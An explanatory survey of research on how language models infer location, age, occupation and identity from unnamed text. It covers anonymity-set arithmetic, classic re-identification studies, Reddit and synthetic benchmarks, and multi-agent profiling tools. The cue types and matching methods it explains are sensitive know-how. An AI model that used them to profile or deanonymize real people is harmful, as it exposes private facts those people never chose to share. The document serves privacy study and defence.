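# How language models infer identities and personal attributes from text without names

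## How can a text identify someone it never names?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often work out personal facts about people from text that contains no names, and in some cases they can work out who the people are. A patient human reader could use most of the same clues. An invented message shows what they look like:

> The night pharmacist at our hospital, the one whose husband stood for mayor last spring, is finally back. She was in that crash on the harbour bridge.

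"The night pharmacist at our hospital" gives a profession, an employer and a shift, and anyone who has seen the staff rota could narrow the possibilities to a handful. The husband stood for office, so his name is on a public list of candidates. The local paper probably reported the crash, with a date and perhaps the ages of the injured. Although each phrase could fit several people, only one person fits them all. The message also reveals a fact about her health that she may not have wanted strangers to know.

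The message contains no *direct identifier*, which is information that points to one person by itself, such as a full name, an email address or a user handle. It can still identify someone through *indirect identifiers*, such as a town, an age or a job, which each fit many people but can single one out in combination. Privacy researchers also call these quasi-identifiers. A *descriptive reference* is a phrase that picks out a person by role, relationship or event instead of by name, such as "the one whose husband stood for mayor". A text's *anonymity set* is everyone who fits what it reveals, and the smaller that set is, the closer the text comes to identifying someone.

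*Attribute inference* means deriving a personal characteristic that the text does not state. For example, an American would probably have written "harbor" and "ran for mayor", so the writer of the message probably learned English in Britain or somewhere else that follows British usage. *Re-identification*, also called deanonymization, means linking a text or account without a name to a particular person, or to another account of the same person. Finding the pharmacist's name in the newspaper's report of the crash would be re-identification. Attribute inference often comes first, because each inferred attribute shrinks the anonymity set.

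A reader can single out the pharmacist without knowing her name, and European regulators count that as identification. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. In its example, a live camera shows a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. The guidelines add that the distinguishing attribute may belong to someone or something connected with the person, as the candidacy in the message belongs to the husband.

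### The writer and the person described

The message exposes both the pharmacist and the person who wrote it, who seems to live in the same city and may work at the same hospital.

Most research on inferring identities and attributes with language models has focused on the writer of the text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as extracting attribute-value pairs, such as a location and "Melbourne", that are true of the text's author. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) allows for text "written by or about" a person, but the people it tries to identify are account holders and interviewees, who produced the words themselves.

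Findings about identifying writers may not apply to identifying the people they describe. A writer with a *pseudonymous account*, one used under a lasting name that is not publicly tied to the holder's identity, may leave hundreds of posts with a small clue in each, along with habits of style. A person described may appear in one sentence, has no say in what it reveals and may never learn that it exists. But that sentence can contain unusually many clues, because people use descriptive references to make clear whom they mean and so tend to pick details that set the person apart. Identifying the writer can also expose the person described, and vice versa. If someone posts under a real name about "my mother-in-law", a marriage record may be enough to find her.

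In May 2020 OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, issued a press release accusing a researcher of misusing grant money, without naming her. According to Data Protection Insider, the release gave her nationality, her gender, her young age, the amount of the grant and the fact that her father worked at the Greek university concerned. The EU's General Court found in 2022 that these details did not make her identifiable. In March 2024 the Court of Justice set aside that judgment because of an error of law, as eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* recounts. The case went back to the General Court, which awarded her €50,000 in damages, Chemistry World reported.

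The disagreement is partly about who is reading. A press release goes to journalists, including investigative ones, and the EDPB concludes from the case that identifiability should be judged by an investigative journalist's skills rather than an average person's. The guidelines also list a person's partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who may hold the missing information. An anonymity set therefore depends on both the words and what the reader already knows. The pharmacist's colleagues could identify her from the hospital message, but a stranger abroad could not.

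### Counting down to one person

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that the message comes from a city of 400,000 people.

| Clue | Residents who fit this clue alone | Residents who fit it and every clue above |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Works at the hospital | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Is a pharmacist | 400 | 40 |
| Works nights | 20,000 | 5 |
| Husband stood for mayor | 8 | 1 |

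The last column gives the size of the anonymity set after each clue. The other clues narrow it to one person without the crash, so the crash can be used to check the answer. Working nights fits 20,000 residents and would be nearly useless alone. The husband's candidacy alone leaves only eight people, so a sensible investigator would start with it.

Multiplying shares can replace the counts in the last column only if the clues are independent. One resident in 80 works at the hospital and one in 1,000 is a pharmacist, so multiplication predicts 400,000 × 1/80 × 1/1,000 = 5 hospital pharmacists. The table shows 40, because pharmacists are likelier than other residents to work at a hospital. Including the night shift (one resident in 20) lowers the estimate to 0.25 people, although five people still fit. Someone who trusted that estimate would stop one clue too early and might settle on the wrong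 pharmacist.

Multiplying each clue's share of all residents can also overestimate the number of matches. If 30% of residents are under 25, this method predicts 12 hospital pharmacists under that age, but the true number may be zero because pharmacists train for years. The correct calculation multiplies each clue's share among the people who match the previous clues: 1/80 × 1/125 × 1/8 × 1/5 = 1/400,000.

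Researchers often do this arithmetic in bits. A clue that fits a share *p* of the remaining people carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a clue that halves the set carries one bit. Picking one resident out of 400,000 takes about 18.6 bits, and picking one person out of the whole world takes 33. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) cite the latter figure in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* to explain why so few facts are enough. Adding bits computed from shares of the whole population is equivalent to multiplying those shares, so it also assumes that the clues are independent. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, gets 29.7 bits for an American's postcode, sex and date of birth by treating them as independent, while noting that sex and age are not. Fewer than 2²⁹ people lived in the United States at the time, so in theory the three facts could identify everyone.

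### Postcodes and film ratings

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Latanya Sweeney, then at Carnegie Mellon University, used 1990 census data to estimate that 87% of people in the United States were each likely to be the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and date of birth. That was 216 million of 248 million people. The share was 53% using town instead of ZIP code, and 18% using county.

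Sweeney was concerned about hospital records, which many American states collected and shared without names but with postcodes, birth dates and sex. For twenty dollars, she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which included the same three facts along with each voter's name and address. Matching the list to the hospital records would link names to diagnoses. The list had 54,805 voters, and there were 365,000 possible combinations of the three facts, so many voters probably had a combination that no one else on the list shared.

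Sweeney's figure of 87%, which people still quote, is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found 63% in the 2000 census and 61% in the 1990 one. Golle could not explain the gap because he lacked details about Sweeney's data, though he suspected that the coarse age groups in the 1990 tables contributed. Her counting rule is another likely cause. It treats everyone in an age band of a ZIP code as likely unique as long as there are no more residents than possible combinations of sex and birth date. A ten-year band has 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations, so the rule would count all 7,300 residents of a full band as likely unique. But birthdays fall at random, so many coincide. Under Golle's formula, a person who shares a ZIP code, sex and birth year with *n* − 1 others has a birthday to themselves with probability (364/365)^(*n*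 − 1). For *n* = 365, the average in that full band, this is about 37%.

Golle's other figures are more relevant to ordinary writing, where people mention their age far more often than their date of birth. Year of birth, ZIP code and sex together single out 0.2% of Americans, and the median person under 50 shares all three with about 200 people. A post that reveals its writer's neighbourhood and age is therefore unlikely to identify them unless it contains other kinds of clues.

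Film ratings can help identify someone whose name has been removed. In 2006 the rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) examined how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their method scores how well each record fits the known ratings and dates. Rarely rated films count for more because having watched an obscure film distinguishes a subscriber far more than having watched a blockbuster. The method reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

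In simulations, Narayanan and Shmatikov tested how few movie ratings they needed to single out a Netflix record, using ratings drawn from the records themselves. Eight ratings were enough for 99% of the records, even with two of the eight wrong and the dates up to 14 days off. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. In the better-known part of the study, they compared Netflix records with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database (IMDb) users and found matches for two. These matches scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates, but nobody confirmed them independently, and Narayanan and Shmatikov call this part of the study a proof of concept.

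The study's lasting contribution was to stop relying on a fixed list of risky attributes. Sweeney could name the risky columns in advance, but in the Netflix data any film could help identify a subscriber, depending on what an outsider knew about them.

### Scoring a method that may decline to answer

The Netflix method can report that it has found no match. Giving no answer when unsure is called *abstention*. When a method can abstain, a single accuracy figure no longer describes its performance. *Precision* is the share of its answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of findable cases that it finds.

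A later test by Sweeney shows the difference between precision and recall. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that about 579 volunteers in a DNA research project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team named 241 of them, and 97% of those names were right, allowing for nicknames, so precision was 97%. Recall was about 40%, because roughly 234 of the 579 were correctly named. If the team had also guessed at the other 338 and been right one time in ten, recall would have risen to 46%, but precision would have fallen to 46%, and some 300 people would have had a stranger's name attached to their DNA.

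Both scores also depend on the *candidate pool*, the set of people or accounts that a method searches for a match. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates but almost never with 10,000. Lermen and colleagues point out that if the person sought is seldom in the pool, most answers will be false however well the method compares candidates. Precision therefore tends to be higher in a test where every target has a match in the pool than in real use.

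### Why free text needed a reader

Sweeney's records and the Netflix ratings were already in tables, so a computer could match ZIP codes and films directly. The message about the pharmacist is free text. To use the phrase about her husband, someone has to recognize that it points to a list of candidates, find the list for the right city and year, and find out whom each candidate married. That kind of work took skill and hours. Lermen and colleagues argue that the effort required protected most pseudonymous accounts, because investigators reserved it for valuable targets. Language models can now do much of this work.

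## How accurately do models infer location, age and occupation from posts?

In the study that set the method for this research, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86% of locations, 78% of ages and 72% of occupations from Reddit comments. Those percentages cover only cases in which a human reader had already worked out an answer. Scores in later tests range from 95% to no better than guessing from population averages. Much of that variation comes from which posts the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

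### The Reddit test

Staab and colleagues randomly sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, about eleven per profile, posted between 2012 and early 2016. Two of the researchers spent a week (112 working hours) reading the profiles and labelling them with what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated each label from one to five for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. The study then scored nine language models against the 1,066 labels, out of 1,184, that had a certainty of at least three ("quite certain").

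Each model received a profile's comments with their dates, and a prompt with instructions to play an expert investigator in a guessing game, reason step by step, and then give three guesses per attribute, best first. The prompt listed the possible answers for sex, relationship status, education and income, and left the other attributes open. The annotators could see which subreddit (topic forum) a comment came from and could use search engines for the hardest cases, but the models could do neither.

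GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

| Attribute | Form of answer | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | two options | 279 | 97.8% |
| Birthplace | free text | 41 | 92.7% |
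| Relationship status | four options | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | free text | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | number or range | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | free text | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | six options | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | five options | 40 | 62.5% |
| All | | 1,066 | 85.5% |

Sex and relationship status make up 42% of the labels and raise the average accuracy. Across the other six attributes, GPT-4 was right 78.5% of the time.

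A program first compared each free-text guess with the label letter by letter. If they differed, GPT-4 judged whether they meant the same thing, as "Austin" and "Austin, Texas, US" do. A person then checked the answers that still had no match. A guess that was right but vaguer than the label, such as Ohio for someone in Cleveland, went into a separate category and did not count towards the 85.5%.

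A single age counted as correct if it fell within five years of the label. If the label was a range, a single guess had to lie inside it. When both were ranges, *a*₁ to *b*₁ and *a*₂ to *b*₂, the marking used their overlap as a share of the shorter range:

(min(*b*₁, *b*₂) − max(*a*₁, *a*₂)) / min(*b*₁ − *a*₁, *b*₂ − *a*₂)

A guessed age range counted as correct if at least 75% of it fell within the labelled range. For someone labelled 25–35, a guess of 30–40 fails because only five of its ten years overlap with the label, while a guess of 28–34 passes because it lies entirely within the label.

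A correct age in this sense is much less precise than a birth year. Golle's median for the number of people with the same birth year, ZIP code and sex is about 200. Replacing the birth year with an eleven-year window would raise that median to roughly 2,000.

The hardness scale measures how much work a human must do to make an inference. Staab and colleagues illustrate it with invented comments modelled on the real ones. At level one, the writer all but states the answer, for example by mentioning a finished Master's degree. At level two, someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at age six, and the reader only has to subtract. The level-three version replaces the age with "first grade", so the reader must also know how old first-graders are. Level four usually requires a search, as when a Swiss writer mentions an obligatory "RS", the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only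 for men. At level five, the reader must infer Athens from a baptism by immersion and childhood walks around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum.

Most of the 1,184 labels were easy, with 74% at difficulty levels one and two and under 8% at levels four and five. For location, age, occupation, birthplace and income together, GPT-4 scored 85% at level one, 78% at levels two and three, 84% at level four and 69% at level five, though the last figure is based on only 13 labels. The higher score at level four probably reflects the kind of difficulty, since the model may already have learned facts that annotators had to look up.

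### What the 85.5% leaves open

Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right. If a comment misled an annotator and GPT-4 in the same way, GPT-4's wrong guess counted as correct. To check the labels, Staab and colleagues had a second annotator review about a quarter of the dataset. Where both annotators were quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%, and directly contradicted each other on only seven. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the 222 agreed labels. The similarity of these two rates supports the claim of near-human performance, but neither measures how often the annotators were right.

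Staab and colleagues ran one test with labels from outside the team, using data from PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics. The data included 100 tweets and a recorded gender for each author, and was balanced between men and women. GPT-4 classified 1,715 of 1,900 authors correctly, or 90.2%. The best competition entry, a program trained for the task, had reached 82.2% on a different set of authors. GPT-4's result is strong evidence that it can infer gender from text, but it is nearly eight points below its score for sex on Reddit. One plausible reason is that the PAN test included every author, whereas the Reddit answer key left out anyone whose sex the annotators could not tell.

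That kind of omission affects the whole Reddit result. With 520 profiles and eight attributes, a complete answer key would have 4,160 entries, so the 1,066 labels cover 26% of them. The other 74% are mostly cases where two attentive readers found nothing they were sure of. Such cases would come up constantly if someone ran a model on all Reddit users, and confident wrong guesses on them would not lower a score like 85.5%. The test therefore does not measure the precision of a model that has to decide when to answer.

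The sample was also unusually rich in clues. Staab and colleagues drew comments only from 381 subreddits that they expected to reveal personal attributes, many of them devoted to a city, state or country. This was a reasonable way to get the broad range of attributes that earlier datasets lacked, but it makes the share of profiles with an inferable location a poor guide to Reddit as a whole. The models did not see the subreddit names, which offset some of the advantage. Annotators had needed those names for 51 labels, and GPT-4 inferred many of those labels from the comments alone.

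For attributes with few options, a constant guess can score well. Always guessing the more common sex is right at least half the time, and if, hypothetically, 70% of the labelled users were men, it would be right 70% of the time. The main results don't include this baseline. A constant guess would help much less with location, which has thousands of possible answers, so the 86.2% accuracy there is more impressive than the 91.5% for relationship status.

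Some attributes have too few labels to measure accuracy precisely. GPT-4 got 25 of 40 incomes right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 76%. It got 53 of 74 occupations right, for an interval of 60% to 81%. These intervals account for sampling error but not for any errors in the labels.

The models may also have scored well because they had seen the comments during training. To test this, Staab and colleagues gave the models the opening of each of the 720 longest comments and asked for the next 50 tokens (word fragments). They inspected every continuation that closely resembled the original and found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme, all of which probably appear in many places online. The check did not cover Anthropic's Claude models, and it would miss comments the models remembered less exactly. But the answer key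 was never online, so recall probably does not explain most of the 85.5% accuracy.

The study's cost comparison matters as much as its accuracy results, because the effort needed to profile someone used to protect most people. GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or four cents a profile. The annotators took 112 hours, which would have cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. The study therefore claims that GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares one person with eight copies of the program running in parallel, so each copy was about 30 times faster than a human. The annotators also had to rate certainty and hardness, which took extra time. Even if these adjustments cut the advantage considerably, GPT-4 makes it affordable to profile thousands of strangers.

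### Invented people with known attributes

The dataset, PersonalReddit, is private because it contains personal data about real people. Staab and colleagues instead released 525 synthetic examples, on which GPT-4 scored 73.7%. But these came from one-question conversations between two chatbots and do not look much like forum posts. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more realistic replacement called SynthPAI.

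They first had GPT-4 invent 300 people, each with values for the same eight attributes and a writing style to match. A language model then played each person in a simulated forum. They prompted the model to choose which discussions the person would join. In each round, a random draw decided whether the person posted, and a weighted draw picked the comment to answer, favouring conversations the person had already entered. They instructed the model to write comments that strongly reflected the person without stating the attributes outright.

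The simulation produced 103 threads and 7,823 comments, about 26 per character. GPT-4 marked which attributes a reader could infer from each comment, and a human reviewed all the comments and corrected the marks. The final dataset has 1,110 profile-level labels.

People could barely tell the synthetic comments from real ones. Forty people judged 1,000 comments, half of them from Reddit, and were right 51.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They took 79% of the synthetic comments for human writing. But they judged each comment on its own, so the test does not show that 26 comments by one character would read as the work of a believable person.

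GPT-4 got 76% of the SynthPAI labels right, the best score among 18 models. It scored 80.0% on location, 69.4% on age and 73.9% on occupation. The models ranked in much the same order as on the Reddit profiles but scored about ten points lower. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright, which the SynthPAI characters avoided.

Because each character's attributes are known, SynthPAI can also be used to check human annotators. Before any correction, the human labels matched the character's true attributes 83% of the time. If PersonalReddit's annotators were equally accurate, GPT-4's 85.5% agreement with them would mean that its true accuracy was anywhere between 68.5% and 97.5%. The low end assumes that GPT-4 repeated all of the annotators' mistakes, and the high end assumes that it was right whenever they disagreed. The annotators'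 error rate on real comments may be quite different, but the wide range shows that estimates of GPT-4's accuracy depend heavily on labels that no user confirmed.

SynthPAI is useful for comparing models or defences, since every research group can run the same test without exposing anyone. It is much weaker evidence about how much real people reveal. The instructions for generating the posts determine how often clues appear, and a model may infer personal attributes more accurately from posts another model wrote as a 45-year-old nurse than from a real nurse's posts. Yukhymenko and colleagues also discarded labels that contradicted the character's profile. This keeps the labels consistent with the profiles, but it removes cases in which the text is misleading, and real posts contain jokes, lies and borrowed phrases that can mislead a model.

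### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have tested newer models on the original Reddit profiles, and outsiders could not do so without access to the data. The closest tests use the same kind of prompt on SynthPAI or on posts by other Reddit users.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran Staab and colleagues' prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a baseline for a defence they were testing. They used SynthPAI and a small set of Reddit posts that they had collected and labelled themselves. All their scores on the Reddit set are multiples of 1/70, which suggests it has about 70 labels.

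*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the single prompt with two more elaborate methods, all running on GPT-4o. The tests used part of SynthPAI and also PANDORA, a dataset of real Reddit users' comment histories. Many of these users gave their age or sex in their "flair", a short tag beside the username, so the labels come from the users themselves.

The table below gives results for the single prompt only.

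| Test | Model | Text | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | GPT-4 | PersonalReddit | 85.5% |
| Yukhymenko and colleagues | GPT-4 | SynthPAI | 76% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4o | SynthPAI | 70.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SynthPAI | 67.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | SynthPAI, 700 labels | 88.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Own Reddit set | 78.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Own Reddit set | 72.9% |
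| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | PANDORA, age and sex of 143 users | 94.8% |

GPT-4o has two scores on SynthPAI from the same type of prompt, and they are 18 points apart. Khan and colleagues used a filtered subset of the labels and marked generously. For example, they accepted the right country when the label was a city, an answer Staab and colleagues would have set aside as too vague. Differences this large make it impossible to read a trend across models from the table. The scores on Yan and colleagues' own Reddit set are also too uncertain to show one. With 70 labels, the 78.6% score has a confidence interval of about 68% to 87%, which includes the original 85.5%.

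The PANDORA result is the strongest answer to the objection about unconfirmed labels. Khan and colleagues removed comments that directly disclosed age or sex, and the single prompt still recovered what users had declared about themselves in 94.8% of cases. That comparison includes only the 143 users for whom all three methods produced usable answers. The result calls for caution because ages were marked leniently, flair can be out of date or untrue, and people who display their age may reveal more in other ways. These users had also written far more than the people in PersonalReddit, with an average of 450 comments each across the full set of 208 users. The test covered only age and sex, so accuracy on location and occupation remains unconfirmed.

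GraphProfiler, the method that Khan and colleagues propose, gives up a little accuracy to show where each inference came from. It turns a person's posts into a network of linked items, such as jobs, places and habits, and records the post behind each one. To infer an attribute, the model must cite the items it relied on. GraphProfiler scored 86.7% on SynthPAI and 84.6% on PANDORA. On PANDORA it returned an answer for every user, while the single prompt failed on seven whose histories were too long for the model to read at once.

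The citations show that clues are spread unevenly across a user's posts. In PANDORA, the method cited a median of about 3% of a user's posts per inference. GPT-4o recovered the attribute 51.9% of the time from the cited posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Khan and colleagues then took 30 users whose attributes the method had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still correct in 73.3% of cases. When they deleted random posts instead, it was correct in 88.3%, so some answers changed without the loss of any important clue. Long histories evidently contain additional clues, so a person who removes the most revealing posts may still be easy to profile.

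*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another elaborate method, AutoProfiler, which looks for any personal detail instead of filling in a fixed list. It divides the work among four copies of a model: one plans, one fetches posts, one extracts details and one resolves contradictions. Using GPT-4, it produced an average of 86 distinct attributes per user from the histories of 250 Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences and accepted all those that the system had rated four or five out of five for confidence, which was 98% of the total. This precision is high, but the judges had only the users' public posts to check against, so the result has the same weakness as the PersonalReddit labels.

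Du and colleagues report that AutoProfiler clearly beats the single prompt on SynthPAI, but Khan and colleagues found the two almost level, at 88.3% and 88.7%. On PANDORA, AutoProfiler finished profiling only 144 of the 208 users, and it failed mostly on those with long histories. It is therefore unclear whether dividing the work among several agents helps.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports much weaker results from a supplementary test on posts by a sample of authors. Models from several providers tried to infer eight demographic attributes from the text of the posts alone. They identified gender correctly 69% of the time, compared with a reference rate of 54% based on how common each category is. For political ideology, the figures were 35% and 31%. On the other six attributes, the models scored at or below the reference rate.

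This need not contradict the high scores. In PersonalReddit, annotators had first confirmed that the attributes could be inferred, and PANDORA's users supplied hundreds of comments each. The recommender study scored its models post by post, and most posts on most subjects probably contain no clue to the writer's income or education. The same model can be highly accurate on a rich posting history and near chance on an ordinary post. Which figure is relevant depends on how much someone has written and about what.

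*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) trained small, specialised classifiers on Reddit comments and found gender and age easier to predict than personality, so small models can detect some of the signal. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model designed for longer reasoning, on 1,384 Twitter accounts belonging to survey participants. The models received the account name and could browse the web, so they were not inferring from text alone. GPT-4o was better at inferring political orientation and socioeconomic status, o3 was better at age, and they were about equal on gender.

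GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, so the table contains no results for the strongest models of late 2026. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that generally more capable models also inferred attributes better, so newer models probably match or exceed these scores, but that is an extrapolation. There is even less evidence on languages other than English. PANDORA's comments were filtered for English, the PAN test used English tweets, and Khan and colleagues list multilingual testing as future work. Accuracy could fall in languages that a model handles less well, although it could rise for location when a language is spoken mainly in one small country, because that narrows down where the writer lives far more than English does.

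## Which cues do models use, and when is an answer only a guess from averages?

Models base some correct answers on details that few people outside one city or trade would mention. Other correct answers are guesses from averages, as when a model assumes that someone asking about software is a man. Accuracy scores do not distinguish between the two, but a guess from averages is wrong for everyone who differs from the average, and it tells an investigator little that they could not have assumed without reading the text.

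### Five kinds of cue

Local details can reveal a writer's location. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment about a "nasty intersection" where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred Melbourne, where some junctions require hook turns, which are right turns made from the left-hand lane. Few other cities use them. Another of their examples names no city but mentions a "1 zone faresaver" ticket and Stanley Park, which together point to Vancouver.

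Dialect and spelling can also suggest where a writer is from. In a comment about who should get a seat, the particles "la" and "leh" and the word "kaypoh" (a busybody) suggest a writer from Singapore. Spelling usually narrows the possibilities less. For example, "harbour" fits most of the English-speaking world outside the United States.

Dates and life stages let a model work out a writer's age, usually by subtraction. The date of the comment matters too, since a writer who watched the moon landing at six was about 50 in 2013 and about 60 in 2023.

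Workplace vocabulary can reveal a writer's education as well as their job. In one of the hardest examples, a teacher complains that colleagues with a "Magister" earn more because of a "fixed salary table". A reader who knows that a Magister is a higher degree can infer that the teacher's highest degree is a Bachelor's.

Finally, some facts are informative only in combination, and they may appear in separate posts. Khan and colleagues describe a SynthPAI character who writes about budgeting for essentials, working part-time and being a student. No single post states an income, but GPT-4o inferred a low income from the posts together.

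### The hook turn as a calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far a cue should move a reader. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that 1% of a forum's posters live in Melbourne, and that a Melburnian is 200 times as likely as anyone else to write about waiting for a hook turn. Before anyone reads the comment, the odds on Melbourne are 1 to 99. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the number of times likelier the cue is from a Melburnian than from another poster:

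1/99 × 200 = 200/99, which is a probability of 200/(200 + 99) ≈ 67%

In a forum of 100,000 people, 20 of the 1,000 Melburnians might use the phrase, along with about ten of the other 99,000. Those ten might be visitors, former residents or people discussing traffic rules. The share of posters who live in Melbourne matters as much as the cue. If that share were only 0.1%, the same phrase would raise the probability that a poster lives there to 17%.

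Now suppose the writer also complains about trams, which Melburnians are ten times as likely as other posters to do. This cue is not independent of the first. Melbourne uses hook turns largely to keep turning cars off the tram tracks, so people who write about hook turns are more likely to mention trams, wherever they live. The correct ratio therefore compares only people who have already mentioned hook turns. If 30% of those in Melbourne and 20% of those elsewhere also complain about trams, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 75%. Treating the cues as independent would put the odds at 2,000 to 99, or 95%. A reader who did that would expect to be wrong about one time in 21, but would actually be wrong about one time in four.

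Cues can also be more informative together than separately. A post about skiing could come from either hemisphere, and so could a post dated July. But a post dated July about skiing on the local slope that morning suggests the Southern Hemisphere.

This arithmetic shows what the evidence supports, not necessarily how a model reaches its answer. It can still distinguish an answer based on evidence from a guess. If members of both groups are equally likely to write a text, its ratio is one and the odds don't change, so any answer the model gives comes from the starting averages.

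### Why some hard inferences are easy for a model

Staab and colleagues wrote the Vancouver example in two versions. In the easier one, the writer also says "here in the western capital of canada". Without that phrase, a person who has never heard of a faresaver ticket must search for it, which moves the example from level two to level four on the hardness scale. The missing phrase matters much less to a model that learned about the ticket in training.

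This would explain why GPT-4 did better on the Reddit labels that needed a lookup (84%) than on those that needed extra reasoning (78%). The gap is weak evidence by itself, because only 38 labels needed a lookup and the confidence interval for their accuracy is about 70% to 93%. Locations were also more common among the lookups, but GPT-4's usual accuracy on each attribute suggests that this explains only about one percentage point of the gap.

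A test on altered comments is more convincing. After a commercial tool replaced names, places, dates and numbers with asterisks, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 53% on the lookup labels, but only from 78% to 64% on the reasoning labels. Lookup answers often depend on recalling facts about a single name, which the model can't do when the name is hidden.

People are also poor at predicting what a model will infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short SynthPAI comments that each revealed one attribute, and asked how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. On average, participants recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. A writer who checks a post before publishing may therefore remove the city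 but leave in workplace vocabulary that reveals their occupation.

### Guesses from group averages

The prompt in the Reddit test offered only "Male" and "Female" for sex, so a model that found no clue still had to pick one. In a separate experiment, Staab and colleagues had a GPT-4 chatbot try to extract personal details from simulated users. One user, a 31-year-old man in Zurich, mentioned clearing a foot of snow from his driveway. The chatbot said the user might be male because men commonly do this in several cultures, but it called the clue inconclusive. A final guess of "male" would count as correct, but the chatbot would have reasoned the same way if a woman had made the same remark.

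If men were 1.5 times as likely as women to write about clearing snow (again an invented figure), a mention of it would raise the chance that the writer is male from 50% to 60%. A model that always answered "male" for these writers would be right 60% of the time, and all its errors would be about women. The hook turn is also only statistical evidence, but its ratio of 200 leaves far fewer exceptions.

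Averages can still improve accuracy across a population, and GPT-4 has learned many of them. Staab and colleagues gave it a few facts from each of 1,000 census records of foreign-born residents of New York and asked it to guess another. To guess sex, for example, it had the person's area, income, age, occupation, birthplace and working hours. GPT-4 was more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. For birthplace, income and sex, it nearly matched a program trained on about 100,000 such records. The records contained none of the residents' writing, so GPT-4's success came entirely from learned correlations between attributes.

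Models make similar guesses when a text contains almost no clues about its writer. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to infer people's gender, race, social status, location and education from ordinary questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" It excluded questions with explicit signs of who was asking. For the cruise question, the model guessed a wealthy, educated, urban white woman, and it explained "female" by an assumed preference for planning ahead.

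Most models defaulted to male, white, urban, well off and well educated. In one part of the study, GPT-4.1 Mini labelled 157 askers male and 53 female, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled more of them female. The models' explanations linked women to empathy, care and planning, and men to technical language. Models often gave no real reason for labelling an asker male.

The study has no record of who asked the questions, so it cannot measure how accurate the guesses are. Panda and colleagues treat every guess as a failure, which is a judgement about how models should behave. The topic of a question gives some information about the person asking, since someone who asks how to become a journalist is probably not retired, but it gives far too little to infer race.

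Panda and colleagues also tested whether such guesses affect the help people receive. They compared a model's ordinary answer with versions written for a man and for a woman. The ordinary answer was closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. This is only suggestive, because the differences were small and the question's topic could explain both the guess and the style of the answer.

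Dialect can lead models to guess class as well as place. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compares 15 sentences in African American English with standard American versions that have the same meaning. For the African American English sentences, models, especially Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, inferred limited schooling, a working-class background and an urban home. For the standard versions, they more often replied that the text was too short to tell. Since only the dialect differed, it caused the difference in responses. The sample is small, and the bias did not appear everywhere. When asked how likely the speaker was to get into trouble, the models nearly always chose "unlikely" for both versions.

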